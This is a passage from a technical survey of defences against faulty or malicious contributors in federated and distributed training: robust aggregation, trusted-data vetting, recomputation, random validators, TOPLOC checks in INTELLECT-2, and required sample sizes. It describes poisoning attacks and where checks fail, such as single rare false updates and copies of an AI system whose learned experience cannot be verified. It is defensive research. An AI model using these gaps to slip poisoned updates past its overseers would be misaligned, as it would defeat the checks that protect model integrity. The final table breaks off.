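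4. It multiplies the updates by their weights and adds them up, leaving out every update that would raise the trusted loss in this round.

The memory in the third step protects honest contributors, whose updates sometimes raise the loss by chance. In the pool of five, with equal starting weights and an even mixture, E's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first round. The server ignores E's update anyway, so the combined update is (0.90, 0.90), slightly shorter than the honest mean.

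Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 trusted recordings from a public dataset. The score was the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With three hospitals training on false labels, Zeno scored 0.01 when it discarded two updates, 0.95 with three and 0.74 with four. Bant, which does not require choosing how many updates to discard, scored 0.96. With four of the five hospitals attacking, Bant scored 0.95, the same as without an attack, but its F1 score, which falls when a detector raises many false alarms, dropped from 0.83 to 0.68.

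The next table shows the percentage accuracy of an image classifier trained by ten contributors, with 500 trusted images. Random guessing would score 10. In the last column, the attackers hid their updates within the normal spread.

| Rule | No attack | 60% reverse the sign | 50% send random updates | 40% hide in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping | 91.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
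| Zeno | 91.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Bant | 86.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 |

The comparison is unfavourable to the older methods. Zeno discarded only three updates, fewer than the number of attackers in every test. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's collapse to its reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's theorem does not require one. Cao and colleagues also reported good results for FLTrust on the same images with up to 60 percent of contributors attacking. FLTrust scored low even without an attack, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it. Bant's results are good, but it lost about four points when nobody attacked. Its rounds also took 65 percent longer than plain averaging, compared with 12 percent on the heart recordings.

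Bant's guarantee requires only one honest contributor, but it assumes that honest contributors hold fairly similar data. For convex losses, it requires B², a measure of how much honest contributors differ, to be at most 1/12. B² is 1 if only half of them have data relevant to a parameter. The error floor has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/N and another proportional to the differences between honest contributors. Neither part shrinks when fewer contributors are Byzantine, whereas the trimmed mean's error floor does, so a pool with few faults may have a better guarantee without trusted data. AutoBant, a variant that searches for the weights that minimise the trusted loss, has a similar guarantee for non-convex losses. In a test with only 100 trusted images, AutoBant broke down while Bant remained stable.

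### What the trusted data must cover

A few hundred examples are easy to collect. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction. The examples must be free of tampering and representative of the task.

To test the second requirement, Cao and colleagues increased the share of one digit among the 100 trusted images. In a balanced set, each digit would make up about 10 percent. When the share was 40 percent, FLTrust's error rate under attack was at most 8 percent. When it was 80 percent, the error rate was 11 percent without an attack but 90 percent under the tailored attack. When all the images showed the same digit, the error rate was 80 percent even without an attack.

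Knowledge that the trusted data do not cover is the hardest to vet. Suppose a hospital's update only teaches the model to recognise a rare disease, and the trusted data contain no cases of it. The update does not change the trusted loss, so its share under Bant is zero. Zeno scores it slightly below zero because of the length penalty, and so ranks it below every update that helps noticeably with common diseases. An update that ruined the model's ability to recognise the rare disease would get the same score.

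### The conflict between vetting and learning

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that anyone who can vet contributions accurately has little to learn from them.

Vetting methods can be divided into two families. Distance-based methods measure how far an update lies from a reference, such as the other updates or the evaluator's own. Behaviour-based methods measure how well the model performs with the update, compared with a reference model. Krum belongs to the first family, and Zeno and Bant belong to the second. FLTrust is closer to the first, because it measures an angle to a reference update, even though that reference comes from trusted data.

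The ability to vet can be defined by an indistinguishability game. A challenger picks a benign or malicious update and shows it to an evaluator, who must use a limited dataset to decide which kind it is. An evaluator who always answers correctly has an advantage of 1. A second game measures the ability to learn. The player must use the same dataset to produce a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible. The player's learning potential is how much better it would do at this game with everybody's data than with only its own.

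For distance-based methods, an evaluator with a perfect test provably has no learning potential. If the test accepts exactly the good updates, the evaluator can try candidates near its reference until one passes, and so build a good model without contributors.

They state that, for behaviour-based methods, the advantage in the first game is proportional to the advantage in the second. The proof sketch relies on how well the evaluator's data represent the whole task. If every model's average loss on those data is within ε of its true loss, the evaluator can judge updates accurately. It can also train a model whose true loss is within 2ε of the best possible, so it hardly needs the pool. If the evaluator could learn a lot from someone else's data, those data must cover something its own data do not, and its test is unreliable there.

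### Experiments on the conflict

Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based methods: Multi-Krum, a limit on update length, and a form of clipping in which each participant measures distance from its own update. Two attackers among 20 participants tried to replace a digit-recognition model with one whose parameters were all zero. With a clipping radius of 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 rounds, but the model also learned nothing when nobody attacked. With a radius of 5, the model learned quickly when nobody attacked, but the attackers reduced almost all its parameters to zero before round 50.

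In a diabetes-prediction task with two attackers among ten participants, all three methods produced models that never diagnosed diabetes. Because most patients in the test set did not have the disease, the error rate was 32 percent, equal to the best result in the study that proposed the task.

These experiments show serious harm, but the theorem about distance applies only to tests that separate good updates from bad ones perfectly. Robust averages are guaranteed only to limit the error. Raynal and Troncoso reply that small permitted errors add up over many rounds. They can, but honest gradients also pull the model back toward its best parameters, and they grow as it moves further away. On a bowl-shaped loss, an attack of limited strength therefore shifts the model by a limited distance.

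One experiment on behaviour-based methods measured how well one of ten participants judged the others' updates as it was given more data. All participants were honest, and an update counted as malicious if it scored worse than a threshold on the full digit dataset. The two methods in the experiment rejected updates that increased the loss or the error rate on the participant's own data.

When the evaluator had an evenly mixed tenth of the training data, about what each participant would hold in a pool of ten, it wrongly accepted 31.5 percent of the malicious updates with one method and 36.9 percent with the other. When it had seen only two of the ten digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. As its data grew, its judgement improved but its learning potential fell. The results for a central server were similar.

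However, counting wrong decisions can exaggerate the damage, because honest updates just on the wrong side of the threshold are hard to classify but do little harm if accepted. Raynal and Troncoso expect deliberate attackers to evade detection more often, which is plausible, but this experiment did not include any.

### A central operator with broad test data

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a model that the server trained only on its 100 trusted digits had an error rate of 21 percent. When the server used those digits to vet 100 contributors, 20 of them Byzantine, the error rate was at most 6 percent under every attack tested. These results contradict Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion that a server with good enough test data might as well train the model alone.

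Vetting can need far less data than learning because the server only has to measure how well the candidate models perform, while learning requires finding good values for all d parameters. By a standard statistical bound, ln(200n)/(2ε²) random test examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of n models simultaneously to within ε, with 99 percent confidence. For ε of 5 percentage points, that is about 2,400 examples for a thousand models and 3,800 for a million, however many parameters the models have. The proof sketch by Raynal and Troncoso assumes the much stronger condition that the data represent every possible model well. This is sufficient for accurate vetting, but they do not show that it is necessary.

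The bound holds only if the contributors have not seen the test examples and the examples come from the same mixture of cases as the real task. Small differences also take many more examples to detect. Reducing ε to 0.1 percentage points multiplies the number needed by 2,500. A single training step often changes accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so a small trusted set detects gross faults much more reliably than slight, persistent ones.

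The argument is therefore strong when the operator's data is missing whole kinds of case, but weak when it only has too few examples of each kind. A company that pools what many copies of an AI system have learned could build a broad test set for familiar work and use it to accept improvements on that work from contributors it does not trust. It could not use that test set to judge what a copy had learned from a situation nobody had thought to include.

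### When checking is easier than finding

Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that trying candidates until one passes a perfect test is inefficient, but they define learning potential by comparing what participants could learn from different data, without accounting for computation time. In some tasks, a contributor helps the pool by saving it computation.

A single multiplication shows that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. Finding them by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, and for numbers with hundreds of digits the difference in work becomes enormous. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A program can quickly check a proof of 1,000 characters, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length to search. A server with a proof checker could in principle find every such proof itself, so it has nothing to learn in Raynal and Troncoso's sense.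 In practice, it can gain a great deal from contributors, and it can accept a valid proof even if every other contributor is Byzantine.

Code tests offer weaker protection because they usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 random tests and a 0.7 percent chance of passing 500. Random tests will almost never catch a program that fails only on one secret input. A contributor who knows the tests in advance can write code that passes them and does nothing else, which is why Zeno draws its examples only after the updates have arrived.

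These checks work for contributions that come with a precise statement of what would make them correct, such as proofs and some code. Gradients lack such a statement, because no short calculation can confirm that a change to a billion parameters improves a model on every input it will receive. Even a proof checker confirms only the theorem as written, so someone still has to decide whether that theorem is the right one for the pool's purpose.

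## Recomputing contributions and random checks

Another machine can check a gradient by repeating the work that produced it. If the two results match, the contributor followed its instructions. Because this check doesn't compare contributors' updates with one another, an honest update passes however unusual it is. The check requires extra computation, and the amount depends on whether the pool repeats all the work or only a random sample.

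### Repeating every calculation

In the scheme that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, proposed, several contributors compute each gradient. The simplest version works like this:

1. The server divides the n contributors into groups of r.
2. All members of a group compute the same gradient from the same data.
3. The server accepts the answer that most members of the group give, and adds up the answers of all the groups.

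A group of r members can outvote up to (r − 1)/2 faulty ones. The server then recovers exactly the sum that honest contributors would have produced. Unlike any robust average, this guarantees that the finished model is identical to one trained without faults.

Chen and colleagues proved that exact recovery from f Byzantine contributors requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. With only 2f copies, f Byzantine contributors could agree on a false answer and tie with the honest ones. All the Byzantine contributors might be in the same group, so every group has to be large enough to outvote all of them. If 1 percent of contributors are faulty, the groups must grow with the pool. The table assumes that each contributor computes one gradient per round.

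| Contributors | Faulty | Copies of each gradient | Different gradients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21 | about 48 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 201 | about 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,001 | about 50 |

The number of different gradients cannot exceed 1/(2α), which is 50 when α is 0.01. A pool of a million machines therefore learns no faster than 50 reliable ones, so full redundancy removes nearly all the gain from pooling.

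Chen and colleagues designed the scheme for pools with a small, fixed number of faulty machines. If only one machine is faulty, three copies are enough for a pool of any size. In their experiments, the scheme was several times to orders of magnitude faster than training with the geometric median, which takes the server much longer to compute than a majority vote.

Most of the growth in the table comes from requiring certainty. If the server draws new groups at random in every round, many Byzantine contributors are unlikely to land in the same one. In a pool of a million with 1 percent faulty, the chance that at least one group of nine has a faulty majority is about 0.13 percent per round. Nine copies take far less computation than the 20,001 needed for certainty, but eight ninths of the pool's work is still repetition.

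### Adding copies after a disagreement

Detecting a fault takes fewer copies than correcting one. At least one of any f + 1 copies comes from an honest contributor, so if they all agree, they are all correct. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, therefore start with f + 1 copies and request f more only when some of them differ. A majority vote then identifies the correct gradient and the contributors who sent a false one, whom the server excludes. The extra copies are needed in at most f rounds, because each disagreement exposes at least one Byzantine contributor. In all other rounds, the scheme roughly halves the number of copies, to 11 when f is 10 and 10,001 when f is 10,000.

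In a second version, the server checks only a random fraction q of the rounds. A contributor that cheats with probability p in each round has at most a (1 − qp)ᵗ chance of escaping detection for t rounds. If q is 1 percent and the contributor cheats in every round, this bound is 37 percent after 100 rounds and 1 percent after 460.

Gupta and Vaidya calculate that when q, the chance of checking a round, is 1 percent, the expected efficiency is at least 99 percent for any number of faulty contributors, f. This figure is misleading for large pools because it averages efficiency across rounds without weighting each round by the work it takes. When f is 10,000, a round with a check takes at least 10,001 times the normal work, so the whole run takes about 101 times as much work as it would without checks. When f is 10, the extra work is only about 10 percent.

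A referee can settle disagreements with far fewer copies. In *Verde* (2025), two or more machines run the same training program and store hashes of their intermediate results, which are short codes that in practice change whenever the data changes. If the final results differ, the referee finds the first training step where the hashes differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, and recomputes only that operation. The correct result wins if at least one machine is honest, but running everything on two machines still doubles the work.

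Even computing each contribution just twice would take up half the machines in an open training run. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives the example of a pool of 320 machines, 160 of which would only repeat the others' work. Its own method avoids this by comparing what machines send with running averages, but it needs a warm-up period in which every machine is honest.

### Random validators and bans

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that repeats only a sample of the work and needs no trusted server. It assumes that all contributors can see all the training data, and that fewer than half of them are Byzantine. One round goes as follows:

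1. Each contributor computes a gradient from a batch of data. A public random number determines the batch, so anyone can later find out which data the contributor should have used.
2. Each contributor splits its gradient into n parts and publishes a hash of every part. This commits it to an answer.
3. Each contributor collects one part from everybody, combines these parts by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
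4. The contributors jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control.
5. This number selects v validators and a target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient and compares it with the published hashes, instead of computing a new gradient of its own for the next round.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the target if the gradient was wrong, and the validator if the accusation was false.

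A contributor must commit to its gradient before it learns whether anyone will check it. Otherwise, it could cheat only in rounds when no one checks. Clipping limits the damage it can do before it is caught.

Contributors could also cheat when they combine the parts in step 3. If the combined result is correct, the clipped differences between it and the individual parts add up to zero. The contributors test this by choosing a random direction after everyone has committed to a result. Each contributor then publishes a single number, the component of its own clipped difference in that direction. These numbers must add up to zero.

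Some violations leave no evidence, for example when one contributor claims that another never sent its data. In such cases, Gorbunov and colleagues let any contributor remove another, but the one who does so must also leave the pool. Each use of this rule removes at least one Byzantine contributor and at most one honest one. In a pool of 100 with 10 Byzantine members, removing one of each leaves 9 Byzantine members among 98, so their share falls from 10 to 9.2 percent.

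In a pool of n contributors training a model with d parameters, each contributor sends and receives data of order d + n². Ordinary averaging of this kind already requires the d term, and the hashes and test numbers add the n² term. With a billion parameters and 1,000 contributors, they add about 0.1 percent.

### How bans remove the error floor

Random checks can remove the error floor left by aggregation rules without memory, because a contributor risks a ban with every false gradient it sends, even one that looks ordinary. Each Byzantine contributor can therefore send only a limited number of false gradients on average, and clipping limits the effect of each. As training continues, the total harm is spread over more rounds, so its effect on the final error goes to zero.

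Gorbunov and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed to bring the length of the gradient down to ε is, apart from constants, at most

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + αn²σ²/(vε²)

The middle term comes from sampling noise and the last from Byzantine contributors. Halving ε multiplies the noise term by 16 but the Byzantine term by only 4, so at high enough accuracy the pool needs barely more rounds than a pool without faults. With momentum and centered clipping alone, the Byzantine term is ασ²/ε⁴, which grows as fast as the noise term and so never becomes negligible.

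The guarantee is weaker for large pools. If a fixed share of contributors are validators, v grows with n, and the Byzantine term grows in proportion to n while the noise term shrinks as 1/n. Making the pool ten times as large therefore multiplies the ratio of the Byzantine term to the noise term by a hundred, so faults become negligible only at a much higher accuracy. This is an upper bound, and real training may do better. If everyone knew how many contributors were attacking in each round, the factor n² would fall to n.

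### Tests with almost half the pool faulty

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 16 contributors, 7 of them Byzantine. The seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked together in every step until the others banned them, and never accused anyone when serving as validators. The researchers tried six types of attack, including reversed gradients, false labels, outdated gradients and small errors hidden within the normal spread.

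One validator per step, combined with strong clipping, was enough against every attack except the hidden errors. With two validators, which took up one eighth of the pool's computation, the model quickly recovered its accuracy after every attack. The pool usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. This is consistent with choosing validators and targets at random, since a single validator per step should then take about 37 steps on average to expose all seven.

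Without an attack, the classifier trained with the protocol was 0.6 percentage points less accurate after 25,000 steps than with ordinary averaging under strong clipping, and 0.1 points more accurate under weak clipping. When the attackers sent false gradients only in every tenth step, they stayed in the pool longer but did less damage at any one time, and one validator was enough.

The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model from 2019, on 16 machines with 7 attackers and one validator. Without an attack, the final loss was at most 1.3 percent higher than with ordinary averaging. Attacks raised the loss for a while, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining from scratch would have taken. In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 attackers and 4 validators, the pool banned every attacker within 100 to 150 steps.

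The language-model results are less conclusive than those for images. They don't cover the hidden-error attack, which was the most effective against the classifier under strong clipping, because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every step. The test with 64 machines covered only two attacks, each run once. Clipping added less than 4 percent to the time per step, but this figure doesn't account for the gradients that validators would otherwise have computed.

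### How many checks a large pool needs

With v validators in a pool of n, each contributor has a v/n chance of being checked in any round, so one that always cheats is first checked after n/v rounds on average. Byzantine validators can stay silent, so if they make up a fraction α of the validators, the average wait for an honest one is longer, at n/(v(1 − α)) rounds. With a single validator, the average wait for a check is about 1,000 rounds in a pool of 1,000 and a million rounds in a pool of a million, which is longer than most training runs. To keep the average at 100 rounds, a pool of any size has to assign 1 percent of its members to checking. Unlike full redundancy, this leaves 99 percent of the computation for learning.

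Accusations are a bigger problem in large pools. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, every participant must recompute the same gradient after each accusation, which takes as much work as a full round of training. Exposing 7 attackers takes about 7 rounds' worth of work, but exposing 10,000 in a pool of a million could take 10,000. A trusted server or a small random jury could settle each case with much less work, though a jury would sometimes have a dishonest majority.

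A contributor can delay detection by cheating rarely, but this doesn't help it send more false updates. If an honest validator has a 1 percent chance of checking each false update, the contributor will send an average of 100 by the time it is caught, whether that takes 100 rounds or 100,000. Random checks therefore work best against harm that builds up over many updates. If a single false update can do the damage, a 1 percent check rate will miss it 99 times out of 100.

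The same arithmetic applies to audits of a finished run. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a provider seals a record of every training step before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. If 100 of 10,000 steps are false, an auditor who repeats 300 steps has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. If only one step is false, the chance is 3 percent.

For a single supplier, the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which deals with companies that run language models for others, calculates that about 3,000 audits are enough to catch a company that cheats on 10 percent of requests with 95 percent confidence, even if each audit detects only 1 percent of false answers. That number is the same whether the company handles a million requests or a billion. A pool of independent contributors benefits less, because checking one contributor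 reveals nothing about the others. Each contributor needs a certain number of checks, so the total grows with the number of contributors, n, but the share of work spent on checking falls as each contributor does more.

### Attackers who return under new names

A ban has little effect if the attacker can rejoin under another name. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a probation period for open pools. A newcomer's gradients are not used in training until randomly chosen validators have approved a fixed number of them, T. If T is 10, a tenth of the pool is Byzantine and 1 percent of members serve as validators, probation lasts about 1,100 rounds on average.

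Probation also removes the advantage of running several identities on one machine. An attacker who splits a machine's time equally between two identities does honest work for each only half the time. Each identity then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks, whereas a single identity given all the machine's time is certain to pass.

An attacker can repeat probation after every ban, so false updates never stop entirely and the proof that the error floor disappears no longer applies. Honest newcomers also have to do work that doesn't help train the model. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic, though their experiments suggest that a model can recover from an attack in less time than a returning attacker would need to complete probation.

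### What a checker must be able to repeat

To recompute an update, a validator needs the data the contributor used. This rules out most hospitals, which can't give patient records to strangers, and phones that hold private messages. Checks also confirm only that the update was computed correctly. If a public dataset contains mislabelled images, a contributor that trains on them correctly will pass every check, even though its update harms the model.

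The calculation must also give the same result on different machines. Processors round numbers and may add them in a different order, which changes the last digits. Even a tiny change gives a completely different hash, so an honest contributor could appear to have cheated. *Verde* solves this with a library of operations that produce identical results on different hardware but run more slowly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts numerical differences within a tolerance, which is easier to add to existing systems but allows errors smaller than the tolerance.

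*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses quick fingerprints of the model's behavior as a lighter record for most of the training run, combined with occasional demands to replay part of it. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this added little overhead for the trainer. A verifier can also ask whether particular data went into the training.

Experience from the outside world is much harder to check. Suppose a copy of an AI system spends a month negotiating with suppliers and then sends an update based on what it learned. A validator can't repeat the negotiations, because the suppliers would respond differently the second time. If the copy kept a log, the validator can recompute the update from it, and a hash published at the time can prove that nobody changed the log later. Neither step shows that the conversations took place as recorded. *ReplayAudit*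 similarly notes that, for training records, a valid hash alone does not prove that anyone carried out the computation.

Evidence from outside the pool could help, for example if each supplier signed its own messages. But the pool would then have to trust the suppliers, and the signatures wouldn't show that their behaviour was typical. The knowledge that Patel hopes copies will bring back from real jobs comes mostly from experience that can't be repeated. Recomputation can check that an update was correctly derived from that experience, but it cannot vet the experience itself.

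### Checking untrusted work in INTELLECT-2

Some kinds of experience are designed to be repeatable. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Anyone could contribute a machine. These untrusted machines generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and the company's own cluster computed the updates. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them.

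A contributor could save money by running a smaller model than the one it had been sent. To detect this, the company used TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*:

1. While the model writes, the contributor regularly takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal layer and stores them in a compressed fingerprint. It does this once every 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
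2. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and computes the same numbers.
3. It accepts the text if the two sets are close enough. Large numbers suffer least from rounding, so honest results match well even on different processors.

Checking is faster than generating because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a whole text at once. Jaghouar and colleagues put the difference at up to a hundredfold. The fingerprints need 8 bytes per token and slowed the contributors by about 1 percent. Validators checked only random samples of the submissions and usually finished within a minute, while each training cycle took more than 20 minutes. By comparison, Ong and colleagues report that it took 986 seconds to make a cryptographic proof that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a single token, and 803 seconds to check it.

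In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never rejected honest work. Using different processors and software changed the order of magnitude of at most 28 of the 128 numbers, and the method tolerates 38. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos changed the order of magnitude of at least 67. Ong and colleagues expect slight modifications, such as a small amount of extra training, to be much harder to detect.

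The fingerprint also can't show which model chose the tokens. A contributor could let a small model write the text and then run it through the large one to obtain valid fingerprints, so INTELLECT-2 also tested whether the large model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. Contributors couldn't pick easy problems, because a formula based on their address and the training step determined which ones they had to attempt. If a file failed a check, the system rejected it, fined the contributor and removed them from the pool.

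These checks show that the right model attempted the right problem, but not that the reported score was correct. Contributors ran the programs and calculated the scores themselves, and the only listed check on a score was that it fell within permitted limits, so a false claim of success would pass. To catch one, a validator would have to grade the answer again, which is easy for math problems with known solutions.

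### Open runs that do not require identical work

Exact recomputation treats any departure from the instructions as a fault, even an improvement. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, wanted contributors to compete by processing more data or tuning their own methods, so their system, Gauntlet, measures whether an update lowers the model's loss. It tests updates against trusted data but, like the recomputation schemes, selects which ones to check at random. In a training run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator tested about 5 contributors per round, kept a running ranking, and averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring contributors.

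Gauntlet also checks that contributors did their own work. It assigns each contributor a different portion of the data, then tests whether their update improves the model more on that portion than on other data. An update trained on the assigned portion should do so, while a copied update should show no consistent advantage.

This is the system behind Covenant-72B, the open run of 2026. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and Lidin and colleagues used 16.9 of them, so almost a third of the submitted updates never reached the model. Some of the rejected updates were probably sound, because the run accepted at most 20 per round and deliberately kept more contributors active than it needed, so that others could replace any that dropped out. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that random testing also allows a contributor with a good record to send one harmful update before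 its score falls. The limit on update length reduces the damage.

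## How the cost of aggregation grows with the number of contributors

An aggregation rule concentrates the work of vetting on the server, whereas random checks spread it across the pool. The server has to process n updates of d numbers each before the next round can begin.

### Running times

The mean takes one addition per number, so its running time is of order nd. The coordinate-wise median is of the same order, because an algorithm can find the middle of n values without fully sorting them. The trimmed mean takes longer by a factor of log n if the server sorts the values. Krum, Multi-Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing measure the distance between every pair of updates, which takes time of order n²d. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the tightest group of n − f updates by examining every possible group, and the number of groups grows exponentially. Allouah and colleagues list these running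 times in *Fixing by Mixing*. Blanchard and colleagues had already rejected the search for the tightest group as prohibitively slow and designed Krum as a faster substitute.

The table shows how many steps each rule takes per parameter when a tenth of the contributors are Byzantine, with steps per contributor in brackets. A step is an addition for the mean, a comparison of two values for the trimmed mean, and a comparison of two updates for the pairwise rules. The last row gives the number of groups to examine.

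| Rule | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (median: a small multiple) | 100 (1) | 10,000 (1) | 1 million (1) |
| Trimmed mean | 660 (7) | 130,000 (13) | 20 million (20) |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, nearest-neighbour mixing | 4,950 (50) | 50 million (5,000) | 500 billion (500,000) |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 10¹³ (10¹¹) | 10¹⁴¹⁰ (10¹⁴⁰⁶) | 10¹⁴¹¹⁷⁹ (10¹⁴¹¹⁷³) |

A server that performs 100 trillion steps a second can average a million updates to a billion-parameter model in 10 seconds. On the same server, Krum takes about 8 minutes for 10,000 updates and 58 days for a million.

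Whether that is too slow depends on how much work the contributors do between reports. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a contributor that trains on a million tokens per round performs about six million operations per parameter. Krum needs about three operations to compare two numbers, so in a pool of 10,000 it adds 15,000 operations per parameter for each contributor, or 0.25 percent. In a pool of a million it adds 25 percent. Pairwise rules are therefore practical for pools of thousands, although a server for 10,000 contributors would need the computing power of about 25 of them to finish in the time a round of training takes.

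Memory can run out before computing time does. To compute the mean, the server adds each update to a running total and then deletes the update. Centered clipping works the same way once the server has fixed its starting guess. The median and Krum need all the updates together. A million updates of a billion parameters each take up about 2 petabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Several servers can split the work of aggregation if each handles some of the parameters. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* notes that the coordinate-wise median then needs no extra messages between servers, while Krum and the geometric median do. For Krum, each server can compute its part of every squared distance, and the servers then exchange one number for each pair of contributors.

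Averaging within groups before applying a slow rule also saves time. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) divides the contributors into k groups and takes the geometric median of the k group averages. Computing the averages takes the server on the order of nd operations, and computing the median takes on the order of kd·log³N, where N is the total number of data points. As with bucketing, one Byzantine contributor can corrupt its group's average, so k must exceed 2f. If a fixed share of the pool is faulty, k grows in proportion to n.

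### Measured overheads

*AGGREGATHOR* (2019), by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, built robust aggregation rules into the training software TensorFlow. The paper reports timings for an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters, trained with 19 contributors, one server and no attackers. Ordinary TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19 percent longer and Bulyan 43 percent longer.

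Aggregation took 27 percent of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35 percent with the median and 52 percent with Bulyan. The median has the lowest order of growth of the three but took a larger share than Multi-Krum, so in a pool of 19 contributors, implementation details probably mattered more than the order of growth. With up to six contributors, the robust rules processed as many gradients per second as plain averaging, but they fell further behind as more contributors joined. Multi-Krum and Bulyan kept up with plain averaging better on a much larger model, because computing the gradients took far longer than aggregating them. DRACO, which repeats every calculation, was always at least ten times slower than the other systems.

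In one test, robust aggregation saved time. Multi-Krum can tolerate damaged updates from a minority of contributors, so the software didn't have to resend data lost on their links. When the network dropped a tenth of all packets, training reached 30 percent accuracy more than six times sooner than it did in TensorFlow with its usual reliable connection.

Newer measurements also suggest that aggregation itself takes little time in small pools. *FL-OA* (2026) compares several robust methods using 30 devices per round, and in all of them aggregation took about as long as plain averaging. The two methods that send updates to outside auditors had longer rounds than the rest.

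### Why a small sample eventually fails

A server can avoid most of the work by requesting updates from only a random sample of contributors in each round, as McMahan and colleagues did with phones. But a small sample can contain a Byzantine majority even when the pool does not. The table is for a very large pool in which 10 percent of contributors are Byzantine.

| Sample size | Chance that at least half the sample is Byzantine in one round | Chance that this happens at least once in 500 rounds |
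|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 56% |
| 17 | 0.0011% | 0.6% |
| 26 | 0.00003% | 0.015% |

If each round independently has a chance P of being bad, the chance of at least one bad round in T rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵀ. Maric and Abbas (2026) point out in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* that this approaches certainty as training continues, however small P is. They add that a bad round does not necessarily ruin the model, because the damage depends on what the attackers send and on the model's state at the time. However, no guarantee covers such a round, and attackers who control the aggregation rule's output can replace the parameters with whatever they like.

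### How large the sample has to be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated a sample size that avoids faulty majorities throughout a run. For T rounds and a required probability p of success, it is enough to sample

ln(4T/(1 − p))/D + 2 contributors per round, where D = ½ · ln(1/(4α(1 − α)))

and the server rounds the fraction up to a whole number. D measures how unlikely a half-faulty sample is. For a sample of size s, the chance of one is at most e^(−Ds), so the chance over T rounds is at most T·e^(−Ds). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula, apart from the 4 and the 2, which allow for the fact that contributors come in whole numbers.

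With 10 percent of contributors faulty, 500 rounds and 99 percent confidence, D is 0.511 and the logarithm is 12.2. The logarithm divided by D is 23.9, so the server samples 24 + 2 = 26 contributors per round. This is more than necessary, since the table above shows that 17 would also meet the target. Allouah and colleagues proved that the formula overestimates the required sample by at most a constant factor, but for these numbers their lower limit rules out only samples of one or two.

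The formula does not depend on the size of the pool, so a pool of 1,000 and a pool of a million both need 26 contributors per round. A pool with fewer members than the formula requires uses all of them. The length of the run matters little because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. A run of 500,000 rounds needs 40 contributors per round.

### Diminishing returns from larger samples

A sample of 26 prevents a takeover but gives a weak guarantee of accuracy, because the server has to prepare for the worst round of the run. In experiments with this sample size, Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 11 faulty contributors, or 42 percent of the sample, although the average sample contains fewer than three. The upper bound on the trimmed mean's κ is then 62, compared with 0.84 for a full pool with 10 percent faulty.

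In a larger sample, the faulty share stays closer to 10 percent, so the server needs a smaller safety margin. Allouah and colleagues therefore give a second threshold:

max{1/(½ − α)², 3/α} · ln(4T/(1 − p)) + 2

In the same example, this comes to 369 contributors per round. The server must then tolerate 67 faulty ones, or 18 percent, and the bound on κ falls to 2.2. Beyond this size, the error caused by Byzantine contributors stays of the same order, because even an unlimited sample would be 10 percent faulty. Extra contributors still reduce ordinary sampling noise, but so does longer training.

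The next table gives both thresholds for 500 rounds and 99 percent confidence.

| Faulty share of the pool | Sample that avoids faulty majorities | Sample for the best order of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
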